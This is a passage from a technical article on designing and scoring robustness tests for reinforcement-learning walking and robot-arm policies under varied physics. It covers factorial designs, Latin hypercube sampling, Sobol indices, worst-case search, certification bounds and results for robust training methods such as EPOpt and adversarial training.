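A fractional factorial runs only some of the corners. The usual half for four factors is the eight corners where the four signs multiply to +1: all low, all high, and the six with two factors high and two low. If the factors are mass, friction, damping and motor strength, the product of the mass and friction signs equals the product of the damping and motor strength signs at all eight corners. The design therefore can't separate the mass–friction interaction from the damping–motor interaction and can estimate only their sum. It also mixes each factor's own effect with the interaction of the other three.

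Gill (2019), in *Two common pitfalls applying design of experiments*, gives an example from a simulation of air combat. It has three factors: the number of jets on one side, their speed, and whether they share targeting data. Gill compared two designs of four settings each, with 100 runs per setting. One design had a baseline and three single changes. The other replaced the baseline with the setting where all three factors were high, which makes it a half fraction. The table shows the estimated effect of each factor on the share of jets that survived, in percentage points:

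| Change | Baseline and single changes | Half fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 15 jets instead of 10 | −4.6 | +5.8 |
| 2,000 km/h instead of 1,500 | −14.8 | −4.4 |
| shared targeting data | +2.0 | +12.4 |

The two designs shared three of their four settings, yet their results differ on whether extra jets help. The one-factor estimate for extra jets combines the true average effect with three interactions, while the half-fraction estimate combines it with one. Gill prefers the half fraction for this reason and because it halves the variance of the estimates. But one interaction can be enough to reverse an estimate's sign, and only testing all eight corners would show whether extra jets help on average.

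For a four-factor walking test, the half fraction leaves out eight of the 16 corners, which saves little testing and could miss failures. Fractions are more useful with ten factors, which have 1,024 corners.

Gill also warns against treating results as independent when runs at different settings share random numbers. Locomotion tests have a similar problem because the same few policies run at every setting. A simple remedy is to calculate the interaction for each policy and then compare the values across policies.

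### Spreading settings through the box

Latin hypercube sampling spreads n settings throughout the interior of the parameter space. The tester divides each factor's range into n equal slices and draws one value from each slice. The tester then shuffles each factor's list of values separately and combines the first value from every list into the first setting, the second into the second, and so on. With 59 settings, each factor takes 59 different values, compared with 11 in the sweeps.

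Covering each factor evenly doesn't guarantee that their combinations are well covered. An unlucky shuffle could consistently pair lighter bodies with more slippery floors, so that no heavy body was tested on a slippery floor. *Sensitivity Analysis*, a guide to testing computer models, warns that such correlations are a risk when there aren't many more settings than factors. It describes low-discrepancy sequences as an alternative that also spreads the settings evenly over combinations.

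Azuki Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, used Latin hypercubes to test a scripted controller for a robot arm that picks up objects. The first stage ran 10,000 settings of eight parameters, including friction and the object's mass, and the arm succeeded in 33.3 percent. The second stage ran another 10,000 in the region where success rates were between 30 and 70 percent. Together with 10,000 runs on a second arm, this took less than 14 hours on one graphics card. A statistical model fitted to the results puts the line of 50 percent success at

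friction = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m),

where m is the object's mass in kilograms. An object of half a kilogram needs a friction coefficient of about 0.56 and one of a kilogram needs 0.82. At 1.5 kilograms the formula gives 1.32, more than the highest value tested. The mass term in the denominator comes from the interaction, and without it the required friction would rise in a straight line. The model is only a rough guide, though. Given one failed run and one successful run, it assigns the higher risk to the failed one 78 percent of the time.

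Independent random draws cover the box less evenly than a Latin hypercube sample, but their chance of missing a failure is easy to calculate. If the policy fails in a share p of the box, n uniform draws all miss the failing region with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.05 and n = 59 this is 0.0485, so 59 draws have about a 95 percent chance of hitting the region.

| Share of the box where the policy fails | Draws for a 95% chance of a hit |
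|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.16% | 1,871 |

Some published failures are common enough for such a test to detect. In *EPOpt*, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) tested a robustly trained Hopper policy on a grid of physical parameters. Its return was 2,848 at the tenth percentile but 1,618 at the fifth, so between 5 and 10 percent of its results were very poor.

The number of factors doesn't appear in the formula, but it can affect p. If a policy fails only when each of four factors is in the worst fifth of its range, the failure region is 0.2⁴ of the box, or 0.16 percent. Random testing would need 1,871 draws for a 95 percent chance of finding that region, while testing all 16 corners would be certain to find it.

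### Measuring interaction with Sobol indices

Sobol indices divide the variation in return among the factors. The tester lets every factor vary independently over its range and calculates V, the variance of the return. For factor i, the two main indices are

first-order index S_i = variance of the average return at each value of factor i, divided by V;

total index T_i = average variance that remains when every factor except i is known, divided by V.

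Francom and Nachtsheim (2025) explain in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* that a factor's total index T_i is its first-order index S_i plus every interaction that involves the factor, so the gap T_i − S_i measures how much the factor interacts with others. If the invented walking scores of 100, 85, 80 and 20 are equally likely, friction has a first-order index of 0.38 and a total index of 0.51, and mass has 0.49 and 0.62. Both gaps are 0.14, the share of the variance that comes from their interaction.

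The standard way to estimate the indices starts with two lists, A and B, each of n random settings. For each factor i, the tester makes a new list by copying A and replacing that factor's values with those from B. Half the average squared difference in return between A and the new list estimates V · T_i, because only factor i has changed. B and the new list share only factor i's values, so the covariance of their returns estimates V · S_i. This takes n(k + 2) settings. *Sensitivity Analysis* puts n at 1,000 or more, so four factors need at least 6,000 settings.

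An emulator, a statistical model that predicts the simulator's output, can reduce the computation needed. Francom and Nachtsheim analysed a ten-input model of how metals deform, and an emulator fitted to 1,000 runs gave about the same indices as two million runs of the model itself. *Co-Design of Rover Wheels and Control using Bayesian Optimization and Rover-Terrain Simulations* (2026) fitted an emulator to 2,000 simulated wheel designs and calculated the indices from 40,000 of its predictions. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) used a method that needs less computation and bounds the total index with derivatives. But it applied the method to a cart and pole falling without a controller, so the result shows which parameters affect the machine's motion rather than which changes the learned policy can handle.

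Walking is a difficult case for these methods. An emulator may smooth over the sudden drop in return where a robot begins to fall. According to *Sensitivity Analysis*, variance-based indices can also be biased when the output's distribution has several peaks, and a walker's returns may have one peak for completed episodes and another for early falls. The indices also assume that the factors are independent, but mass and inertia change together if the tester is modelling denser material. Even accurate indices don't show which combinations of parameter values make the policy fail.

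Testers can get some of that information from random settings they have already run, by comparing the parameters of failures and successes. *RoboLab* (2026) does this for robot arms. It varies camera position, object distance and other conditions together, then trains a neural network to estimate which values are most likely given a success or a failure.

### One factor against a random background

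Another design varies one parameter over a set of values while drawing all the others at random, usually from their training ranges. An ordinary friction sweep shows how well a policy controls the nominal body at each friction level. When the other parameters are randomized, each point in the sweep is an average over many different bodies at the same friction level.

In the invented example, low friction lowers the score by 15 points at nominal mass. If the mass is equally likely to be nominal or high, low friction lowers the average score from 90 to 52.5. That is a loss of 37.5 points, and the additional 22.5 come from the interaction. Because the curve is an average, very low scores on a few bodies may barely lower it, so the tester should also plot a low percentile of the returns.

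This design needs only slightly more episodes than ordinary sweeps. Each point already averages 100 episodes, and the tester can draw a new background for each episode. The four curves no longer share a nominal point, so there are 44 points instead of 41. Using the same list of backgrounds at every level keeps chance differences between draws from distorting the curve's shape.

The background range affects the result. *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (2026) randomises mass, joint damping, friction and motor strength on Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant, with mass between 0.5 and 2.0 on every body. If a policy was trained on such ranges, a tester can move friction outside its training range while keeping the other three parameters within theirs. If a policy was trained only at nominal physics, the other three stay at their nominal values and the test is an ordinary sweep of friction. To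 compare the two policies, the tester must use the same background range for both.

The Morris method needs even fewer tests. It starts from a random setting and changes each factor once, in turn, without changing it back. *Sensitivity Analysis* lists 4 to 10 random starts as typical, which means 20 to 50 settings for four factors. If the same change in friction has very different effects from different starts, friction either interacts with other factors or has a curved effect of its own. The method can't distinguish between these two explanations.

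### Searching for the worst setting

A search uses the results so far to decide where to test next. Zouitine and colleagues used an algorithm called CMA-ES to find the worst parameters for each new policy, which their static-model method needs. CMA-ES draws a group of settings from a bell-shaped distribution over the box and runs the policy at each. It then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the settings with the lowest returns and draws again. They ran six groups of 100 settings.

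With two or three parameters, policies trained with a plain grid did at least as well on average as those trained with the CMA-ES search. On a scale where ordinary training scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1, the grid policies had an average worst-case score of 2.04, compared with 1.88 for CMA-ES. The search didn't save computation with two parameters either, since a grid with ten levels per parameter has only 100 settings. With four parameters, the grid would have 10,000 settings, so a search that tests 600 would take much less computation.

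Another option is to train an adversary. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024), a network learns to make a four-legged robot fall by manipulating its commands, its observations and the pushes it receives. The test then reduces the permitted disturbance until the robot can withstand the adversary. To test physical parameters, the adversary could choose one mass and one friction value at the start of each episode and be rewarded when the policy's return is low. Shrinking the permitted ranges until the adversary no longer succeeds would show roughly how small a combined change can make the policy fail. *Adversarial Body Shape Search for Legged Robots* (2022) used a similar method to search for body shapes that harm trained Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid policies.

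If a search finds a failure, the tester should repeat that setting with new episodes to rule out bad luck. A search that finds no failure may have missed the settings that cause one, so testers comparing training methods should give every policy the same search budget.

### Implausible corners and failures inside the box

Some corners describe bodies that nobody could build. For example, one corner of Kim and Sreenath's ranges for mass and inertia combines half the nominal mass with 1.5 times the nominal inertia. If the body part is a thin uniform rod, matching those values at the same length would require putting all the remaining mass at its two tips. A slightly more extreme corner would be impossible at that length. Random sampling can also produce such bodies, though less often.

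The tester can remove physically impossible robots from the uncertainty set before running any policy. In *Sampling Strategies for Robust Universal Quadrupedal Locomotion Policies*, Rytz, Ly and Havoutis (2025) accepted a randomly generated robot for training only if the simulator's own joint controller could hold it in its normal standing pose for two seconds without a collision. A test could use the same filter. Rytz and colleagues also favoured robots on which their policy did moderately well, which makes sense in training but would remove the failures from a test.

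A robot that can stand under changed physics may still be unable to walk. Similarly, the search in *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) exposed weaknesses in two-legged and four-legged controllers, but it can't guarantee that a robot could cross the terrains it generates. One check is to train a new policy only on the setting where the original failed. If the new policy walks well, the setting is feasible and the failure counts against the original policy. If it doesn't, the result is inconclusive, because the training may have been inadequate.

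The worst setting may also not be at a corner. Some corner must have the lowest return if, whenever one factor varies and the others stay fixed, the return never drops below the lower of its values at the two ends of that factor's range. From any point in the box, the tester could then move each factor in turn to its worse end without raising the return, and finish at a corner. In Kim and Sreenath's test, the return dipped at 0.6 times nominal inertia, below its value at 0.5, so real policies can violate this condition.

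Zouitine and colleagues' results contain clearer examples. With two uncertain parameters, the worst setting for their starting Hopper policy was a friction of 2.13 and a torso mass of 0.1. Both parameters ranged from 0.1 to 3.0, so this setting is on an edge of the box of possible settings, well away from the corners. For Ant, the worst setting was inside the box, at a torso mass of 0.68 and a front left leg mass of 0.608. After a round of further training, it moved to the corner with the lightest torso and leg in seven of ten runs. So the worst setting depends on the policy, and a list of bad settings found for one policy may not include the worst ones for another.

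The reported values all fall on ten evenly spaced levels, from the bottom of each range to a tenth of the range below the top. The true worst settings could therefore be between those levels or at the upper limits.

### A budget for Hopper

Rajeswaran and colleagues' four Hopper factors suit a worked example because each range is centred on its mean, which serves here as the nominal setting. These means differ from Gymnasium's defaults, so the tester would have to train the nominal policies at the mean values.

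| Factor | Nominal | Lowest | Highest | Step between sweep levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| torso mass | 6.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 0.6 |
| ground friction | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| joint damping | 2.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| armature (added joint inertia) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.1 |

Before the test, the tester should check that the foot's own friction doesn't mask the floor's. With five policies and 20 episodes per policy at each setting, the costs for one training method are:

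| Part of the test | Settings | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| nominal setting and four sweeps | 41 | 4,100 |
| corners | 16 | 1,600 |
| uniform random settings | 59 | 5,900 |
| total | 116 | 11,600 |

This is less than one percent of the full grid. For comparison, Chen and colleagues' main test covers 220 conditions across several kinds of task and requires 22,000 episodes per algorithm.

The sweeps come first because their results can be added to predict the return at every other setting. At each corner, the tester predicts the return from the sum of the four separate losses and compares it with the observed return. For a random setting, the tester estimates each loss by interpolating between neighbouring sweep levels. If the observed returns are close to the predictions at nearly all 75 joint settings, the sweeps were a good guide to joint changes in this box. If one corner is far worse than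 predicted, the tester can run its six pairs and four triples with 1,000 more episodes.

Searching 600 settings per policy, with one episode each, adds 3,000 episodes for the five policies. Repeating each policy's worst setting 20 times adds another 100. This brings the total to 15,700 episodes, about 1.1 percent of the episodes in the grid.

A tester who can't run this many episodes should first reduce the number of levels in each sweep. Testing five levels per factor instead of eleven would save 2,400 episodes and still include the nominal setting and both ends of each range, which the corner comparison needs. Leaving out the corners would save only 1,600 episodes, and 59 random settings would be unlikely to find a failure that occurs only near one corner.

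## How do scoring and sampling choices change which policy looks robust?

Two testers can run the same policies at the same settings and still disagree about which one is more robust, because they summarise the returns differently. Suppose that two policies have these invented scores at four levels of one factor:

| Policy | Nominal | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90 | 80 | 30 |
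| B | 80 | 78 | 76 | 60 |

Each row is a raw return curve. The usual ways of reducing a curve to one number give different winners:

| Score | How to calculate it | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| average over levels | mean of the four returns | 75 | 73.5 | A |
| worst tested return | lowest of the four | 30 | 60 | B |
| mean of the worst half | mean of the two lowest | 55 | 68 | B |
| retention at the severe level | severe return divided by nominal return | 0.30 | 0.75 | B |
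| pass rate with a threshold of 50 | share of levels with at least 50 | 100% × 3/4 = 75% | 100% | B |
| pass rate with a threshold of 80 | share of levels with at least 80 | 75% | 25% | A |

Policy A's lead in average score depends on how many severe levels the tester includes. Adding a fifth level where A scores 30 and B scores 60 would change the averages to 66 for A and 70.8 for B, putting B ahead. If the severe level has weight p and the other three share the rest equally, A's average minus B's is 12 − 42p, so A leads only when p is below about 0.29. An average is most meaningful when its weights match how often each condition occurs.

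A policy can have a good average score even if it falls under some conditions. In *Learning Robust Options by Conditional Value at Risk Optimization* (2019), a Hopper trained for average performance easily jumped over a box at the ordinary friction of 2.0, but slipped and fell at the rare value of 0.1.

The mean of the worst fraction of results, also called conditional value at risk, is a compromise between the average and the minimum. Testers can apply it to settings, as in the table, or to episodes. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) averages the worst two of 20 episodes on MuJoCo tasks with added randomness. This measures how a policy performs in unlucky episodes within one environment, while the worst half in the table measures how it performs across the settings where it scores lowest.

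A pass rate depends on the criterion for passing as well as on the threshold. In RobustRLlib, Chen and colleagues tested robot arms that open a drawer. Two training methods each succeeded in 99.6 percent of episodes under changed physics, but one kept the arm's joints within a safety budget in 84 percent of episodes and the other in none.

### Does a higher curve mean slower degradation?

A policy with a higher nominal return can outscore another across a whole sweep even if its return falls just as fast. If one policy scores 100, 95, 85 and 70 and another scores 80, 75, 65 and 50, both lose 30 points. The first policy also has higher retention, 0.70 against 0.63, because 30 points is a smaller share of its nominal score.

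RARL's higher nominal returns raised this problem in 2017, and it recurs in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019). Its two methods beat the baseline on most MuJoCo bodies both with and without disturbances, so their higher returns under disturbance don't by themselves show that they degrade more slowly. Return curves that cross are better evidence, because a higher nominal return can't explain the advantage under changed physics. In some sweeps in *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a rival method, PolyGRAD, did slightly better than the paper's own method at nominal physics but worse when the physics changed.

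Absolute loss and retention can also disagree. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, ran seven robot-arm policies under 22 kinds of disturbance, one at a time, and reported both scores. Three of the policies illustrate the difference:

| Policy | Success without disturbance | Success with disturbance | Points lost | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniVLA | 79.0% | 39.7% | 39.3 | 50.2% |
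| AVA-VLA | 95.0% | 49.7% | 45.3 | 52.3% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0% | 57.4% | 37.6 | 60.4% |

UniVLA's success rate fell by fewer points than AVA-VLA's, but UniVLA had lower retention and succeeded less often under disturbance. GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA had equal success rates before the disturbance, so their ranking is the same on all three scores.

Retention, the ratio of a policy's perturbed return to its undisturbed return, can make a poor policy look robust. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, perturbed the observations of policies that land a simulated spacecraft, and averaged each policy's return over several sizes of perturbation. A weak PPO policy, which performed close to a random baseline, had a retention between 1.28 and 1.47. A much better SAC policy fell to 0.59 under one type of perturbation. Ranking by retention would put the weak policy first, but Mohan and colleagues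 warn against reading its scores as genuine robustness. The perturbations sometimes acted as noise that happened to help it.

Similarly, a Hopper policy that only stood still would collect about 1,000 points on almost any floor, so its retention would be near 1. Retention also depends on the zero point of the reward scale. If a policy's return falls from 100 to 30, its retention is 0.30, but adding 100 points to every return would raise that to 0.65 without changing the robot's behaviour. The ratio may be meaningless for HalfCheetah, whose return can be negative.

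A fixed reference avoids dividing by each policy's own nominal score. Chen and colleagues convert the average return R at a setting to

score = 100 × (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low),

with the same two reference returns for every method. For Hopper these are −20.27, from a random policy, and 3,234.3, from an expert. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for policies that use learned models of their environment, likewise divides the area under each return curve by a constant. This puts different tasks on one scale but keeps any head start, so readers still need the nominal scores. They also need to know the baseline for any reported gain, since RobustRLlib compares methods both with their own base algorithms and with the average of standard ones.

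### How the chosen range decides the result

The ranking of policies may depend on the strongest disturbance tested. In *LIBERO-MOR*, π0.5 and TBD-VLA looked equally robust under mild motion blur in the camera images, retaining 67 percent and about 68 percent of their success rates. Under strong blur, π0.5 retained 0.5 percent, while TBD-VLA still retained about 68 percent.

Testers also need to know which test values of a physical parameter lie inside the training range. Chen and colleagues trained walking policies for a humanoid robot with five methods. Three methods varied the physics during training, with friction between 0.2 and 1.1 and link masses between 0.7 and 1.3 times nominal, and the other two used nominal physics. Of the 31 test conditions, two were nominal, six were inside the training ranges, 18 were on their edges and five were beyond them, including a friction of 0.1 and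 a mass of 1.5 times nominal.

Chen and colleagues based their performance score on the five conditions outside the training ranges. An average over all 31 conditions would mostly have covered physics that three methods had been trained on and two had not. It would have fairly tested whether varied training helps within the expected range, but it would have revealed little about how policies cope with physics that nobody planned for.

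Equal percentage changes in different parameters aren't equally severe. Chen and colleagues' main test changes gravity, body shape and motor strength by 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent in both directions and groups the results by distance from nominal, but a 40 percent change in one factor may be much easier to handle than a 10 percent change in another. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) changed both the mass and the friction of a simulated car by 25 percent. For three of its four policies, changing friction alone moved the failure rate by 1.5 to 3.6 percentage points, while changing mass alone moved it by less than half a point.

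It also matters whether a parameter is raised or lowered. Raising friction may change nothing, as in Kim and Sreenath's sweeps, while lowering it can make a foot slip. Testing at 0.5 and 1.5 times nominal mass also produces unequal effects. Under the same force, halving the mass doubles the acceleration, but raising it by half cuts the acceleration by only a third. Testers who want halving and doubling to count equally can space the levels evenly on a logarithmic scale.

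Researchers can make severities comparable by finding, for each factor, the level at which an ordinary control policy loses a fifth of its return, or by measuring a real machine. Chen and colleagues found a command delay of 83 milliseconds in the hardware logs of a two-armed robot. This matched the second of their four test levels, so they could tell that the top two levels were harsher than the robot's actual delays.

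With very wide ranges, the worst case can also come from an implausible body. Zouitine and colleagues suspect this hurt their method on Ant, where almost zero mass and friction made the motion chaotic.

### Episodes and training seeds

Returns vary between episodes of one policy as well as between training seeds. *Let's Play Again* (2019) studied how much a single trained agent's scores vary on Atari games, which researchers had mostly overlooked while focusing on seeds. Only the variation between episodes matters when deciding about one finished policy, but evaluating a training method requires accounting for both.

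Suppose the average returns of policies from different seeds have a standard deviation of 500, and so do the episodes of any one policy. With S policies and n independent episodes each, the standard error of the overall mean is

√(500²/S + 500²/(S·n)).

| Policies | Episodes per policy | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 229 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 224 |
| 3 | 128 | 384 | 290 |
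| 10 | 20 | 200 | 162 |

Running a hundred times as many episodes barely reduces the standard error, while doubling the number of policies reduces it a lot. A tester who treated the first row's 100 episodes as independent would report a standard error of about 70, less than a third of the correct value. Chen and colleagues, like Herremans and colleagues, avoid this mistake by averaging within each seed first. The third row matches the design of Chen and colleagues' humanoid and drawer tests, which used three seeds and 128 episodes per condition.

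Differences between seeds can look like differences between methods. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) compares two groups of five TRPO runs on HalfCheetah. All ten runs used the same settings apart from the random seed, yet the groups differed significantly (p = 0.0016). *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and Castro, 2021) reports that conclusions based only on average scores on an Atari benchmark often changed after accounting for the small number of runs.

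Error bars don't always reveal how unreliable a method is. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO and SAC 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks and compared the runs by their average return over training. Only about 32 percent of the distributions were compatible with a bell curve. On one task, 30 percent of the PPO runs failed, but a band of one standard deviation around the mean didn't include them, and a band of one standard error would be even narrower.

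Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. That takes many more runs than most robustness papers have. If 30 percent of runs fail, for example, a test with five seeds will include no failures 17 percent of the time.

### Two opposite errors in the worst case

A coarse grid tends to make the worst case look too good. If Hopper is tested at ten friction levels, starting at 0.1 and spaced 0.29 apart, two consecutive levels are 0.39 and 0.68. A policy that falls only between 0.45 and 0.65 will pass at all ten levels, however many episodes are run at each.

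Noise has the opposite effect. Each tested return is an average over a limited number of episodes, so some come out too low by chance, and taking the minimum favours those. Suppose a policy's true return is 2,000 at every setting, single episodes have a standard deviation of 500, and the tester runs 30 at each setting. Each average then has a standard error of 91. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the lowest average will typically be:

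| Settings tested | Expected lowest average | True lowest return |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,860 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 1,770 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,700 | 2,000 |

The policy seems to get worse as the grid grows, even though it hasn't changed. Tanabe and colleagues enlarged their grids in the same way, with 30 episodes per setting, so noise may account for a little of the decline in their worst returns, but it can't plausibly account for M2TD3's drop from 4,130 to 100 on Ant. The error is also smaller when one setting is clearly worse than the rest, because chance then has little effect on which average is lowest.

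Tanabe and colleagues took each policy's minimum score and then averaged over ten policies. This doesn't remove the error, because each minimum is, on average, below the policy's lowest true return on the grid. Rerunning the setting with the lowest score on new episodes, as after a worst-case search, is a better check. The new average is unbiased for that setting, but another setting may be the true worst, so the new average's expected value is at or above the lowest true return. Together, the two estimates give a rough idea of where that return lies, but neither covers the gaps between grid points.

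Worst-case scores also depend on whether averaging over policies comes before or after taking the minimum over floors. Suppose one policy returns 3,000 on a rough floor and 1,000 on a smooth one, and another does the reverse. Averaging over policies first gives 2,000 on both floors, so the worst case is 2,000. Taking each policy's minimum first and then averaging gives 1,000, which is the relevant score for someone who will use a single policy.

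### Certifying nine combinations of mass and friction

GS and colleagues designed their test for a buyer who can run a policy but can't inspect it. In the mass and friction test, a simulated car has to reach a goal safely, so the task is navigation rather than walking. An episode fails if the car doesn't complete its task or if its accumulated safety cost exceeds 100. They trained four policies, one seed each, and ran each policy for 10,000 episodes at every combination of 0.75, 1.00 and 1.25 times nominal mass and friction.

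For each cell of this grid, they calculated an upper confidence bound on the failure rate. With k failures in N episodes, the bound is the failure rate p at which

probability of k or fewer failures in N episodes = δ.

To have 90 percent confidence that all nine bounds hold, they divided the permitted error of 0.10 by nine, which gives δ ≈ 0.011 per cell. A cell passes if its bound is at most 5 percent.

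All four policies failed in all nine cells. The best was TRPO-Lagrangian, a version of TRPO that penalises safety costs in training. These are its observed failure rates, with the upper bounds in brackets:

| | Friction 0.75 | Friction 1.00 | Friction 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass 0.75 | 5.25% (5.78%) | 4.78% (5.29%) | 4.59% (5.09%) |
| Mass 1.00 | 4.68% (5.19%) | 4.81% (5.32%) | 4.80% (5.31%) |
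| Mass 1.25 | 4.61% (5.11%) | 4.64% (5.14%) | 4.67% (5.18%) |

Eight of the nine observed rates are below 5 percent, so "fail" means only that the test didn't establish a rate of at most 5 percent. Without the correction for nine tests, five of the cells would have passed.

Decisions this close to the limit can flip by chance. In a separate test at nominal physics, the same policy failed in 4.60 percent of episodes, too many to pass. With slight random noise added to its actions, it failed in 4.44 percent and passed. The difference is well within sampling error, so the noise probably didn't make the car safer.

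Even 10,000 episodes per cell are too few to show whether mass and friction interact for this policy. The light car on the slippery floor failed 0.60 percentage points more often than the separate effects predict, but the standard error of that figure is about 0.43 points. For the version of PPO with a safety penalty, lowering friction from 1.25 to 0.75 raised the failure rate from about 11 to 18 percent whether the car was light, normal or heavy. Separate sweeps of mass and friction would have predicted those joint results well, but this may not be true for legged robots, which can lose their balance.

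A pass would apply to one frozen policy at the tested combinations of settings, with starting conditions drawn the same way as in the test. It wouldn't cover a mass of 0.9, a change in damping, or another policy from the same training method. GS and colleagues call the passing settings a certified region, but the statistical guarantee applies only to the grid points.

The certificate also depends on the safety budget. In a test with small disturbances to the car's observations and actions, TRPO-Lagrangian's upper bound averaged 46 percent with a budget of 25 (the policy's cost limit in training), 5.2 percent with 100 and 2.3 percent with 250.

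Their guarantee for the car's reward is nearly empty. At nominal physics the average reward was 23, but the lower bound was −277. The formula subtracts

(b − a) · √(ln(1/δ) / 2N),

where a and b are the lowest and highest rewards assumed possible. A margin of 300 implies an assumed range of 20,000 points, far too wide for a task with an average of 23. The same margin is much less of a problem for their Ant policy, which averaged 2,863.

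Certifying a failure rate takes far fewer episodes when failures are rare. For a single setting, 45 episodes without a failure establish a failure rate of at most 5 percent with 90 percent confidence. The tester needs 77 episodes if one fails and 2,275 if 100 fail. Correcting for nine settings raises the requirement when none fail from 45 to 88 episodes per setting. Without that correction, 20 episodes without a fall at one setting show only, with 90 percent confidence, that the walker's chance of falling there is below about 11 percent.

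## What do the tests show about robust training methods?

Tests since 2016 show that robust training usually raises a policy's average return under changed physics. But policies trained this way still fail at some settings, including settings inside their training range.

### Early results, 2016 to 2020

In 2016, Rajeswaran and colleagues trained ordinary Hopper policies, each with a torso mass of 3, 6 or 9, then tested each one at masses across that range. Even a slightly different mass made the policies unstable, and Hopper fell over as it moved forward. They then trained a policy with EPOpt, which draws a new body for every episode and learns only from the 10% of episodes with the lowest returns. It uses all the episodes early on, because learning only from the worst ones at that stage made training unstable. With torso masses drawn from a bell curve centred on 6, the EPOpt policy hopped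 well at almost every mass from 3 to 9.

EPOpt also did well in a joint test. Its policy, trained with four varying factors, kept a high return over more combinations of torso mass and friction than a policy trained only at the average values. It also did better than a policy trained with ordinary domain randomization, which learns from all the episodes.

Two years later, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined EPOpt with two other base algorithms, PPO and A2C. On Hopper and HalfCheetah they varied motor power, torso density and joint friction, and counted an episode as a success if the robot walked 20 metres. They trained some policies only at the default values and others across a range around each default. The hardest test was a joint one, with all three factors outside those ranges at once.

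The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five runs. The last column combines three tests in which the physics differed from training.

| Body | Method | Trained and tested at default | Trained and tested in the box | Tested outside the training settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | PPO | 86 | 40 | 10 |
| | EPOpt with PPO | 59 | 81 | 21 |
| | A2C | 15 | 11 | 2 |
| | EPOpt with A2C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
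| HalfCheetah | PPO | 97 | 95 | 39 |
| | EPOpt with PPO | 100 | 99 | 53 |
| | A2C | 85 | 92 | 41 |
| | EPOpt with A2C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

PPO with ordinary domain randomization failed in 60 percent of Hopper episodes, even with physics from its training range. EPOpt doubled the success rate in that test, but its runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 29 points. With A2C, EPOpt never learned to walk, even on HalfCheetah, where A2C alone did well.

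Packer and colleagues tested six tasks, four of them simpler than walking, and concluded that ordinary algorithms trained on varied physics generalise better than specialised methods. EPOpt with PPO, a specialised method, was a partial exception. It succeeded in 85 percent of episodes within the training range, compared with 77 percent for A2C and 71 percent for PPO, but A2C did better outside the training settings.

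### One adversary or several

RARL's adversary pushes on the body. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, studied an adversary that instead adds its output to the motor commands. They suspected that a policy could learn the pattern of a single adversary's disturbances. They compared this to a robot walking east in a wind from the north or south. If the wind at each point always comes from the same side, the robot can learn to push against it, but it may lose its balance when the wind stops.

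One test paired each trained policy with adversaries from other training runs. Policies trained against one adversary did well against that adversary but badly against the others. Policies trained against three, with one drawn at random for each episode, also coped with adversaries they had not trained against.

They then tested the policies on combinations of mass and friction. For Hopper, both factors ranged from 0.7 to 1.3 times nominal. For HalfCheetah and Ant, mass ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 and friction from 0.1 to 0.9. Domain randomization trained on these same ranges, while the other methods trained at nominal physics. These are the average returns over ten seeds:

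| Body | PPO | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,182 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 | 2,662 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,659 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 | 3,864 |
| Ant | 6,336 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 | 6,743 |

A single adversary made little difference on any body, unlike in RARL's 2017 results. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that RARL may have benefited because its designers carefully chose where the adversary's forces act. Three adversaries raised Hopper's average return by 73 percent but Ant's by less than 2 percent.

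Training with one adversary did help Hopper in another test, which raised friction for some parts of the body or floor and lowered it for the rest. The average return was 472 for PPO, 913 with one adversary and 1,598 with three. The test may be less varied than it looks, because the foot's friction may override the floor's. With nominal values of 2.0 for the foot and 1.0 for the floor, the eight combinations would produce only two contact frictions, 1.4 and 2.6.

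On HalfCheetah, domain randomization scored 32 percent less than PPO over the range it had trained on. Its policy did better than PPO's on slippery floors but much worse elsewhere. The method aims for the highest average return over that range, so the training failed. When Vinitsky and colleagues changed the friction range to 0.5–1.5, domain randomization became the most robust method on HalfCheetah. The choice of range can therefore affect whether training succeeds, as well as which conditions it covers.

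### Worst cases and averages in RRLS

In 2024, Zouitine and colleagues compared five methods on the three-parameter boxes of their RRLS benchmark. TD3, an ordinary algorithm, trained only at nominal physics. Domain randomization and M2TD3, which trains against unfavourable parameter values, used the whole box. The other two were RARL and NR-MDP, whose adversary interferes with the motor commands. Each method had ten seeds and 5 million training steps. The table shows the lowest return over a grid of settings, then the average:

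| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
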